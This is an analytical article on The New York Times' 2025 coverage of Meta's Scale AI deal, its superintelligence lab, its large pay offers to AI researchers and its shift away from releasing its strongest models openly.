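# The New York Times on Meta's 2025 superintelligence lab and the contest for AI researchers

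## Why did Meta invest in Scale AI and start a new lab, according to The Times?

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns nearly all its money from advertising. In June 2025 it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On June 30 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Superintelligence is a loose term for an AI system more capable than the human brain. In articles that month, chiefly by Mike Isaac and Cade Metz, The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg made these moves because he had concluded Meta was falling behind in AI and was prepared to spend almost anything to catch up.

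Meta already had experience in AI. According to Metz's explainer in The New York Times, *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?* (2025), the company (then called Facebook) tried to buy the AI start-up DeepMind in 2013 but lost to Google, and Zuckerberg decided to build his own lab. He hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by finding patterns in large amounts of data. LeCun's group became FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Meta set up a second team, led by the executive Ahmad Al-Dahle, to spread generative AI across its products.

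Meta also released its main models, the Llama family, openly, so anyone could download and run them. OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models closed, and outsiders could use them only through the companies' own products or a paid interface. Zuckerberg hoped developers would build on Llama and so entrench Meta's technology, but the release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went wrong.

### The reporters and their unnamed sources

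Metz covers artificial intelligence, robotics and other emerging technology, and Isaac covers the large Silicon Valley companies. A third Times reporter, Eli Tan, began covering the story in July. The Wikipedia entry *Meta Superintelligence Labs* cites an article he wrote that month on the lab's strategy and another he wrote with Isaac in October on its job cuts.

The Times names few of its sources in the June coverage. It describes the rest by their number and how close they are to the subject, as in "two people with knowledge of the matter", or more loosely as "people close to him". When it gives a number, readers can tell that a claim has more than one source, but not whether those sources worked for Meta, worked for a rival trying to keep its staff, or had an offer from Meta. In a bidding war, all of them have some reason to slant their accounts.

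Syndicated copies of a Times article can leave out details about its sources. Slashdot's *Meta Is Creating a New AI Lab To Pursue 'Superintelligence'* quotes the June 10 Times article with its original attribution, to four people who knew the company's plans. Aletihad's *Meta creating new AI lab to pursue ‘superintelligence’* (2025), which the Abu Dhabi outlet ran from the Times news service, cites only "sources" and omits a passage about management trouble at Meta.

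### From first talks to a signed deal

Bloomberg first reported the talks on June 8, citing people familiar with the matter, in *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion* (Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025). Meta declined to comment. Scale, which Wang co-founded in 2016, uses large numbers of contract workers to clean and label text and images for AI training. Its customers included Microsoft and OpenAI, and Meta was already an investor. On June 9, Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg was personally recruiting a team of about fifty.

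On Tuesday, June 10, Metz and Isaac reported in The Times that Meta was preparing to unveil a lab devoted to superintelligence, that Wang would join it, and that Meta was in talks to invest billions of dollars in Scale and bring over some of its other employees. They also reported pay packages of seven to nine figures for outside researchers. Two of their four sources described management struggles, staff turnover and several product releases that had fallen flat. Meta and Scale declined to comment. The reporters credited Bloomberg with the earlier news that Wang was joining the lab.

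The Information, a subscription technology news site, first reported the terms of the deal, $14.8 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly forming superintelligence lab amid Llama 4 Behemoth delays* (2025) relayed those figures the same day. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Meta takes $15B stake in Scale AI in bid to catch competitors* credited The Information for news of the deal, and The Times and Bloomberg for news of the lab. The Times reported on the lab a day after Bloomberg's first article about the recruiting. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset*, a column published the same day, drew on conversations with people close to the deal and independently confirmed many of the details in the Times and Bloomberg reports.

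Meta and Scale announced the agreement late on Thursday, June 12. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale would stay independent and sell more of its services to Meta. Wang would leave with a small group of colleagues but keep his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta was paying cash for nonvoting shares.

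The price implies a value for the whole company:

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

Scale said the deal valued it at "over $29 billion". Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), gave the investment as $14.35 billion, which implies a valuation of $29.3 billion. That is a little more than double the $13.8 billion at which investors valued Scale in 2024. The premium was probably smaller than that suggests, because Bloomberg had reported earlier in 2025 that Scale was discussing a tender offer (a sale of existing shares) at a $25 billion valuation, and Meta's price was about 17 percent above that. The valuation was still high, at about 34 times Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million.

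Isaac and Metz reported the confirmed deal on June 13. Ticong (2025) drew on their article and Scale's announcement in *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab*, which describes the investment as Meta's first major minority stake in another company and its second-largest deal ever, after the $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. Besides Wang, Meta got data services and infrastructure for training and testing its models.

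Commentators disagreed about how much of the price was for Wang. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, thought Meta was more or less buying Scale's talent without buying the company. He also noted that Scale was a far bigger business than Character.AI, the chatbot start-up from which Google had hired staff in a similar deal the year before. One weakness of Scale's business was that its customers included Meta's competitors. One person told Platformer that Scale expected Google DeepMind and OpenAI to leave, for fear that Meta would learn something from their orders. Meta had agreed to spend dramatically more with Scale.

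### Why Meta took 49 percent and not the whole company

According to the Wikipedia entry's summary of the June 13 Times article, Meta kept its role in Scale muted to avoid scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency. The FTC had sued Meta in 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to crush young competitors. The trial had taken place that spring, and Judge James Boasberg had not yet ruled. A full takeover of a large AI supplier would have given the government another example of the conduct it was challenging.

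CNBC reported the same motive, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the terms with those of earlier deals between Microsoft and Inflection AI, Amazon and Adept AI, and Google and Character.AI. In each earlier deal, a large company hired staff from a start-up without acquiring it.

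Taking a minority stake lowered the legal risk but did not remove it. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) noted that federal regulators can investigate deals that confer no control, though they had rarely done so. Their authority comes from Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers mergers and acquisitions, and Section 8, which covers people who hold posts at competing companies. Section 8 could apply to Wang, a Meta executive with a seat on Scale's board, but only if the two companies compete.

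David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at Boston College, said in Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships* that the non-voting stake gave Meta "a lot of protection" but that the FTC might still want to review the deal. Senator Elizabeth Warren and a coalition of advocacy groups called for an investigation. The coalition's letter to the FTC, Public Citizen's *FTC Should Investigate Meta-Scale AI Deal*, describes the transaction as a de facto acquisition. In June 2025, Meta could not have counted on winning the FTC's older case, though Boasberg eventually ruled in its favor and The Information wrote that he had demolished the agency's arguments piece by piece.

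The antitrust explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. Scale also had a commercial reason to stay nominally independent, since Google and OpenAI would have been even less likely to keep sending work to a Meta subsidiary.

### Metz's explainer on superintelligence

Within days of the announcement, Metz published a question-and-answer explainer on what a superintelligence lab was supposed to do. He began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, and called it an ambitious goal with no clear path to success. Superintelligence would be even more powerful. He said both terms were loosely defined and that people cannot agree on how to measure human intelligence, let alone compare it with a machine's.

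Metz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told President Trump that AGI would arrive before the end of his term, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it within one to two years. "But there is no hard evidence," Metz wrote. The optimists were extrapolating from years of steady improvement as companies fed their systems more data. Metz was cautious because the companies had by then used up just about all the English text on the internet and had turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He cited recent papers from Apple and Arizona State University that found the newest systems could lose accuracy as they worked through problems with many steps. The one outside expert he quoted, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State, did not believe AGI or superintelligence was anywhere near. Metz cited only Altman and Amodei for the opposite view,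 and their companies had an interest in the claim.

Metz wrote that leading researchers already made millions of dollars a year and wanted to work on the most ambitious projects, so money alone might not attract them. "That is why Meta is using the superintelligence label," he wrote. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. Metz cited nobody at Meta for it, and his support was Kambhampati's remark that such terms had become more a matter of branding and advertising than a technical one.

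Only one sentence in the explainer is about the danger of powerful AI. In an answer about Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, Metz mentioned that Sutskever was among those who believed such AI could harm humanity. The sentence before gives the company's stated plan to release its technology only once it has proved completely safe. None of the questions is about whether people could control a machine more powerful than the human brain, or what precautions Meta intended to take. That is thin treatment for a guide to superintelligence, since fear of such machines was a large part of why people knew the word.

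### The June 27 account of what went wrong

*In pursuit of Godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, which Isaac and Metz published at the end of the month, explains Meta's decisions most fully. Their account begins in April. Zuckerberg had publicly promised that the new Llama would be a "beast", and he wanted it to match OpenAI's systems and run voice-powered chatbots. At Meta's AI conference that month, the model fell short of its rivals, the voice features were not ready, and many developers left underwhelmed.

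Meta had also published results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, in which Llama 4 equalled or beat comparable models from OpenAI and Google. Independent researchers soon worked out that the testing made one of the Llama 4 models look more advanced than it was. In the best-known case, Meta entered a version tuned for conversation on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, but released a different version for download. Isaac and Metz reported that the AI team had wanted Llama 4 to look strong despite its disappointing real results, that nobody had told Zuckerberg about the customised tests, and that he was upset when he found out.

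Isaac and Metz also gave some older causes. Meta had less experience than its competitors with reinforcement learning, which others were using to build systems that "reason" through a problem before they answer. At the end of 2024, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models that were more capable than Llama and cheaper to make. Isaac and Metz wrote that DeepSeek had built them on Llama, which would mean that Meta's openness directly caused its embarrassment. This overstates how much DeepSeek relied on Llama. DeepSeek trained its flagship models from scratch, and only some of the smaller models it released in January 2025 were Llama models further trained on the output of DeepSeek's own system.

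The Times reports that Zuckerberg's first remedy was "to throw more bodies at the problem". As the AI division grew from a few hundred people to more than 1,000 in two years, infighting broke out among managers. Some engineers burned out under Zuckerberg's round-the-clock style and left. In May he sidelined Al-Dahle and stepped up the search for people to lead a new lab. Executives also discussed "de-investing" in Llama, though a Meta spokesperson said the company remained fully committed to it.

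How well the reporters sourced each of these claims varies a good deal.

| What Isaac and Metz reported | Whom they cited |
|---|---|
| Zuckerberg knew Meta was falling behind and found it unacceptable | "people close to him" |
| He began emailing outside researchers around the end of 2024 | two people |
| The AI team wanted Llama 4 to look good despite its results | people with knowledge of the matter, no number given |
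| Nobody had briefed Zuckerberg on the customised tests | two people |
| Meta had less experience with reinforcement learning | no source given |
| Rapid growth led to infighting and departures | no source given |
| Meta talked to Perplexity, an AI search company, about buying it | two people |
| Zuckerberg approached Sutskever, who declined | two people |
| Meta was in talks to hire the investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman | one person |

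The claim about the briefing deserves the most suspicion, because it clears Zuckerberg of the benchmark affair and blames his staff, and much of the rest of the article relies on people close to him. The claim may well be true, but the article contains no reply from anyone on the Llama team, and the spokesperson's quoted statement covers only Llama's future. The general diagnosis is better supported, because Llama 4's weak reception was public and other journalists interpreted the lab in the same way. On June 10, Goldman (2025), in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, called the lab a "bold bid for relevance" in the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

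Isaac and Metz acknowledged that Bloomberg and The Information had already reported some of the details. One was probably the WhatsApp group in which Zuckerberg and his top executives planned their response. The Wikipedia entry attributes that detail to Bloomberg's June 9 article.

The article also discloses that The Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of its news content in AI systems, and that both companies deny the claims. The lawsuit is relevant because OpenAI was the main target of Meta's recruiting and appears throughout the article. The disclosure mentions no dispute or licensing agreement with Meta.

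### The later account, and the founding of the lab

Zuckerberg and Wang gave their own version sixteen months later, on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), came out on October 12, 2026, the day Meta launched the model of that name. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts that Zuckerberg began asking people for advice in April 2025, shortly after the Llama 4 release. Wang was in a staff meeting when he got a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was talent density, meaning that a few very good people matter more than a large staff, and its second was a willingness to start from scratch.

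The two accounts agree on the main point, that Llama 4 disappointed Zuckerberg and he decided to rebuild. The memo reads like a response to the problem Isaac and Metz described, that the division had at least tripled in size and got worse at its job. The accounts differ on Wang's role. On the podcast he is the author of the plan, while in the 2025 narrative he is one of several people Zuckerberg courted, met through friends and well connected in AI but "not known for having deep technical expertise". They also differ on the starting point, since the Times reported that Zuckerberg was writing to outside researchers months before the April call.

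The podcast version comes first-hand from the two people who were on the call. But they were promoting a new model at the time, and a story in which a clear-sighted memo leads to a new lab suits them both better than one about a scramble. Zuckerberg's June 30, 2025 memo to employees, which Fortune (2025) published, supports part of their version. In it, he wrote that he had spent months putting together the founding group for a "small talent-dense effort".

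That memo created MSL. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that the change covered all of Meta's AI work. FAIR and the other existing teams moved into the new division, along with a new group that would develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer, and Friedman took charge of AI products. Gross followed in July, confirming within a week or so the hiring talks that Isaac and Metz had attributed to a single person. Zuckerberg named eleven new hires and told employees that work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 would continue while the new group began research on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

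## How large were the pay offers, and how firm are the figures?

In June 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta's largest offers to AI researchers were about $100 million. By the end of July the newspaper had named a researcher who accepted about $250 million. Both figures are total pay promised over several years, mostly in stock.

The New York Times first reported the size of Meta's offers on June 10, as seven to nine figures. That range runs from $1 million to just under $1 billion, so readers could not tell what a typical offer was. The offers went to dozens of researchers at leading AI companies, according to the passage Slashdot quotes, and Aletihad's copy of the article adds that some had agreed to join.

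A few days later, Metz's explainer cited four people familiar with the effort who said packages went as high as $100 million. On June 27, Isaac and Metz reported that Zuckerberg and his colleagues had contacted more than 45 OpenAI researchers that month. Some received formal offers, and at least four people accepted. At least one offer was as high as $100 million, according to two people. The two articles' $100 million figures agree, but both are maximums, and neither article gives the number of years the packages cover or the share paid in stock.

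### Matt Deitke's $250 million

The New York Times' *A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250 Million Pay Packages* (July 31, 2025) follows Meta's negotiation with Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently helped found a start-up. Zuckerberg phoned him, and Meta offered about $125 million in stock and cash over four years. Deitke wanted to stay with his company and said no. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta raised its offer to about $250 million over four years, of which up to $100 million might come in the first year. Deitke asked his peers what to do. Some urged him to accept, and he did.

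Two people with knowledge of the talks gave the paper this account. Meta declined to comment and Deitke did not respond. The Star in Malaysia republished the article under licence as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars*. Deitke did talk to GeekWire, which covers Seattle's technology companies, about leaving his start-up, Vercept. His comments, in which he called Meta's project "the most exciting bet I've seen", confirm the move but do not confirm the pay.

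Spread evenly, the package comes to:

$250 million ÷ 4 = $62.5 million a year

If the first year pays the full $100 million, the other three pay less:

($250 million − $100 million) ÷ 3 = $50 million a year

The Times compared the deal with Stephen Curry's latest four-year contract with the Golden State Warriors, which was worth about $215 million, or $35 million less. Basketball teams, unlike AI companies, also have a salary cap. The comparison is fair for the size of the deal but less so for its certainty, because a basketball player's salary, unlike the value of this deal, does not depend on a share price.

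The Times overstated pay when it wrote that it had soared into the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Deitke, its largest example, would average $62.5 million a year and could get at most $100 million in any year the article describes. He is also the only person named at that price, although the headline refers to researchers in the plural. Three people familiar with the process told the reporters that Meta's initial offers to engineers were around the mid-tens of millions. That is probably the most useful figure in the article, but it got far less attention.

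Even so, pay had risen a great deal. In 2012 Google paid $44 million for three University of Toronto academics who had built a landmark image-recognition system. Two years later Microsoft's head of research compared the price of a top specialist with that of a quarterback prospect, when many such players made about $1 million a year. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a DeepLearning.AI article, puts top pay at up to $500,000 in 2017 and more than $700,000 for leading software engineers around 2023.

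Many of the young researchers had help with their negotiations. The Times described unofficial agents and entourages, and Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* highlights the group chats in which researchers shared details of their offers. The Ringer (2025) quoted the investor Sarah Guo as saying that people were negotiating packages for a fee, "like agents for athletes". These networks made it easier for reporters to find people who knew the size of an offer, but those people had a motive to pass on the high figures, since every published record raises what the next candidate can ask for.

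Meta also offered computing power. One person told The Times that the company had promised some candidates 30,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI calculations, for their own research. At a rough price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $900 million, more than three times Deitke's whole package. Researchers would not own the chips, but few employers could offer so many.

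### From a headline package to money received

A company that pays in stock usually grants a number of shares that "vest" in instalments, meaning the employee receives each instalment on a set date if they still work there. Its value depends on the share price that day, and someone who leaves early forfeits the rest. For example, if Deitke's package had paid its maximum of $100 million in the first year and he had left at the end of that year, he would have given up the remaining $150 million.

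Companies can attach other conditions to their offers. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, would get more than $200 million over several years. Most of it would come as stock (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*), and the money depended on Pang meeting specific milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. He left for OpenAI within months, so he probably received only a small part of the reported sum.

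A package can also overstate how much a recruit gains. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included cash bonuses and compensation for equity that recruits forfeited by leaving their jobs. For example, a researcher who gave up $30 million of unvested OpenAI stock would need $30 million from Meta to break even.

The sums were still unusually large. Fortune (2025) put median annual pay for a Meta research scientist at around $400,000, before stock and bonuses that could double or triple the total. Deitke's average annual pay would be about fifty times the tripled figure.

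### What Meta denied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave larger figures than the Times, as did WIRED and The Wall Street Journal. Meta replied mostly through Andy Stone, a spokesman, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer.

| Reported figure | Average per year | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: $100 million signing bonuses to many OpenAI staff | A single payment | Bosworth disputed the type of payment and the number of people |
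| WIRED: up to $300 million over four years | $75 million | Stone called the claim false |
| The Times: about $250 million over four years for Deitke | $62.5 million | Meta declined to comment |
| Bloomberg: more than $200 million over several years for Pang | Not clear | Meta confirmed that it had hired him |
| The Wall Street Journal: up to $1.5 billion over six years for Andrew Tulloch | $250 million | Stone disputed the description of the offer |

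In June, Altman claimed on the podcast *Uncapped* that Meta had made giant offers to a lot of people on his team and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Both claims suited him because they made Meta look desperate and his staff look loyal. But within two weeks, Gurman and Wagner (2025), in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team*, named Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren as recruits, and Fortune (2025) judged Altman at least partially incorrect. He could still say that these were not his best people, though Zhao was one of the original developers of ChatGPT.

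According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Bosworth told employees that Meta was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that those people "do command a premium". He said the $100 million was total compensation, not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, wrote on X that they had not received $100 million sign-on payments. He called that "fake news" but did not say what they did get. Neither man contradicted The Times, which had written about packages and had never called the money a bonus.

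In July, Stone went further, telling WIRED that its $300 million claim was untrue and that people had "misrepresented" Meta's packages "all over the place". He gave no correct figure, so his denial could mean that the sums were invented or that one offer had a slightly different total or schedule.

The largest figure is the hardest to count as pay, because part of it assumed a rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years, moved to OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In the summer of 2025 WIRED reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen of the start-up's staff and offered one of them over $1 billion. Stone replied that Meta had made offers to only a handful of people, one of them sizable, and that the details were off. The Journal then put Tulloch's offer at up to $1.5 billion,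 which Stone called "inaccurate and ridiculous". 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) summarizes the Journal as reporting that the total depended on both top bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's stock.

Tulloch refused the offer, but he joined Meta that October, according to a Journal report relayed by Ha (2025) in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch heads to Meta*. Thinking Machines said he had left "for personal reasons". Nobody has disclosed what he accepted, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. The $1.5 billion that some people cite as his salary is the disputed maximum value of the offer he refused.

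The Deitke figure is firmer than any of these. It comes from two sources close to the talks and describes an offer he accepted. Meta did not comment on it, though the company was quick to attack other numbers that summer. Still, the figure is not backed by a document or by any statement from Deitke about his pay.

### Was it worth the money?

Two Meta employees told The Times that the company believed absurd-looking offers would pay for themselves if the new hires could raise revenue by even half a percent. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so half a percent is roughly $820 million a year, or thirteen times Deitke's average annual pay. Jordi Hays, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, compared the offers with Meta's capital expenditure. If Zuckerberg was spending $80 billion on that in one year, Hays argued, another $5 billion or more for a world-class team was obviously worth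 it. That $5 billion is about 6 percent of the $80 billion, and would buy twenty packages the size of Deitke's.

The argument is strongest if talent is very unequal and the best people determine how well a company uses its hardware. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding start-up Replit, told Isaac and Metz to think of some AI researchers as "1,000x engineers". A bad decision about how to train a large model can waste months of computing time, so paying a lot to avoid one is reasonable. But Hays's comparison shows only that Meta could afford the pay, not whether a particular 24-year-old would make the difference or whether the same money would have done more if spread across a hundred good engineers.

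A former head of North American recruiting for DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a big name attracts other talent, but that even a gifted team needs cohesion. "It's not great to just have a trophy case of researchers," she said. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, doubted that money alone would solve Meta's talent problem. Some researchers told Isaac and Metz that Zuckerberg had not laid out a clear mission for AI beyond better advertising.

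Altman expressed that doubt in a memo to his staff, saying that missionaries would beat mercenaries. The refusals partly support him. Ilya Sutskever declined to join Meta, and both Deitke and Tulloch rejected their first offers. But Deitke and Tulloch later joined, Deitke after Meta doubled its offer, and it is difficult to tell from outside whether a first refusal was conviction or bargaining. OpenAI also used money to compete for staff. Bosworth told CNBC that Altman had made counteroffers, and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI later sped up the vesting of new employees' stock and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

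The offers plausibly hurt morale among Meta's existing staff, but the effect is poorly measured. TipRanks, citing Business Insider, reports that at least eight people left MSL in its first two months. Most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said some attrition was normal for an organization of that size. The veterans may have resented newcomers who were paid fifty times as much, or rivals may have offered them more in an overheated market.

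### Who stayed and who left

Some of the new recruits left almost at once. Ethan Knight quit TBD Lab, the core group of about fifty people inside MSL, after less than a month and returned to OpenAI, as a Meta spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025). Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal also left that summer, but Meta said they had never joined the core group. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) dismissed that distinction as hair-splitting. Meta had a point about Agarwal, who had arrived from DeepMind in April, before the superintelligence lab existed. The Decoder also cites a Financial Times report that Zhao had threatened to go back to OpenAI. He stayed, and Meta made him the lab's chief scientist.

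By late August Meta had paused most hiring for the division. The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes a memo under which Wang's staff would review essential hires case by case each week. But Wang said on X that Meta was "only investing more and more" in the lab.

Tulloch stayed at Meta for eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported his departure on September 9, 2026, citing one person briefed on the matter. Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, the day before. The Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the move. With Pang at OpenAI, Meta had now lost two of the three people whose reported offers drew the most attention in the summer of 2025. That is a poor result if Meta aimed to keep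 them, though both may have done valuable work before they left.

Meta kept recruiting through 2026. By TNW's count, it hired five founding members of Thinking Machines that spring. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that in August it also hired Metz, another of the start-up's founders, who had returned to OpenAI earlier in the year. Others left Meta for Thinking Machines, and TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* lists among them James Sun, a software engineer who had spent nearly nine years at Meta. It describes Meta's packages as "seven figures, no strings attached", the bottom of the range The Times gave in June 2025. TNW reported in August 2026 that the biggest salaries in the industry were by then at Anthropic.

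## Did Meta give up open models, as The Times said it might?

Meta stopped releasing its strongest models openly, but it still released some open models. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that leaders of the new lab had discussed dropping Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. Within nine months Meta had done both. In August and October 2026 it published two models that anyone can download, but it kept its newest, Muse Wonder, closed.

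### Why Meta gave its models away

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that developers want to adapt a model to their own data, run it on their own machines and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its prices or rules. Meta would benefit if Llama became the industry standard, he wrote, because outsiders would improve it and no competitor could dictate terms to Meta, as Apple had done with its phones. He also said that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little revenue.

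*Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), an AFP article in The Star, reported that some people doubted his motives even then. They thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. Their view is compatible with the letter, since a company that is behind has less to lose by sharing.

One drawback of openness is that rivals can build on the model too. In June 2025, Isaac and Metz overstated how much DeepSeek relied on Llama. In July, The Times made the milder claim that DeepSeek had released its chatbot "thanks in part to Meta's open source code", which is easier to defend because DeepSeek's early models closely followed Llama's published design. Meta also paid for all the training itself. Siegler writes in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* that Meta had asked partners to share the expense, but none agreed because they could have the model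 for free.

Releasing a model openly also makes misuse harder to stop. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users and fix faults. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, its maker can do none of this, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Zuckerberg argued in his letter that openness is safer overall, because more people can inspect the models and because governments and large companies, which have far more computing power, can keep small bad actors in check. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but weaker for biological weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once and a defence can take years to develop.

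### The "de-investing" report

Isaac and Metz reported on June 27 that Meta executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The executives had also discussed adopting closed models from competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The article does not say how much they considered cutting, or whether the outside models would replace Llama in Meta's products or only supplement it.

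The anonymous sources were a better guide to Llama's future than Meta's official statement. The spokesperson affirmed Meta's commitment to Llama and promised several more releases that year, but did not deny that the discussions had happened. Meta released no new flagship Llama model in the rest of 2025, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the model that eventually came out as a clean break from the Llama family.

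### The July 14 article

Eli Tan's article appeared two weeks after Zuckerberg announced the lab. The Bangkok Post reprinted its opening as *Meta’s superintelligence lab weighs a major strategy shift* (2025). Citing two people with knowledge of the matter, Tan reported that a small group of the lab's top members, including Wang, had talked the previous week about abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model. He called any such move a philosophical change as much as a technical one, and quoted Yann LeCun's earlier prediction that "the platform that will win will be the open one."

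Investing.com summarized the rest of the article in *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. After the company announced the new lab, the teams working on the model stopped running new tests on it. The discussions were preliminary, nobody had made a final decision, and Zuckerberg would have to approve any change.

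OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* preserves the original headline, which was equally careful. Tan was less exact in writing that Meta open-sources its models by making "the computer code public". The trained parameters matter most to developers, which is why Siegler and others prefer the term "open-weight". Llama's licence also had restrictions that open-source software normally lacks, such as requiring the very largest technology companies to get Meta's permission to use it.

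Siegler noted that Kalley Huang of The Information had backed up the report. He suspected that people inside Meta were leaking the discussions to stop the company from abandoning open models. If he was right, the sources had a motive to make the plan sound more advanced than it was. Tan's statement that nothing was final guarded against such exaggeration.

### Was Meta's position "unchanged"?

A Meta spokesperson responded that the company's position on open-source AI was "unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta would keep releasing leading open models, had never released everything it developed, and expected "to continue training a mix of open and closed models". The spokesperson did not comment on Behemoth, according to TechCrunch's report, which BusinessGhana reprinted as *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

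Zuckerberg's earlier comments partly support the statement. On a podcast in 2024 he said, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He added that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. TechCrunch also pointed out that Meta already used more advanced closed models internally, including for its Meta AI assistant.

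But Meta avoided the question with a statement that was literally true and still gave readers a poor idea of what was coming. Meta had kept some models to itself, but not the ones it offered developers as its best, and openness was Llama's main selling point against OpenAI. Siegler compared the statement to the rewriting of history in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and said, correctly, that closing the lab's main model would be a massive change of strategy.

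Zuckerberg gave a clearer signal on July 30, 2025, sixteen days after Tan's article, in a letter on "personal superintelligence", his term for powerful AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, quoted him as wanting to share the benefits as broadly as possible. But he also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back open-sourcing. When asked about it, Meta again told reporters that its position was unchanged, according to Dataconomy.

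In the letter, Zuckerberg gave only safety as a reason. On an earnings call the same day, he added a commercial one. He said some new models were too big for most outsiders to run, so Meta had to ask whether releasing them would mainly help competitors. In the 2024 podcast remarks, the only reason he gave for withholding a model was responsibility.

### What Meta released

Meta never released Behemoth. By late August 2025, Notebookcheck had reported that Meta abandoned the model after disappointing tests and started over under Wang's team. Meta's leaders had also explored licensing other companies' models, which fits what Isaac and Metz had reported in June.

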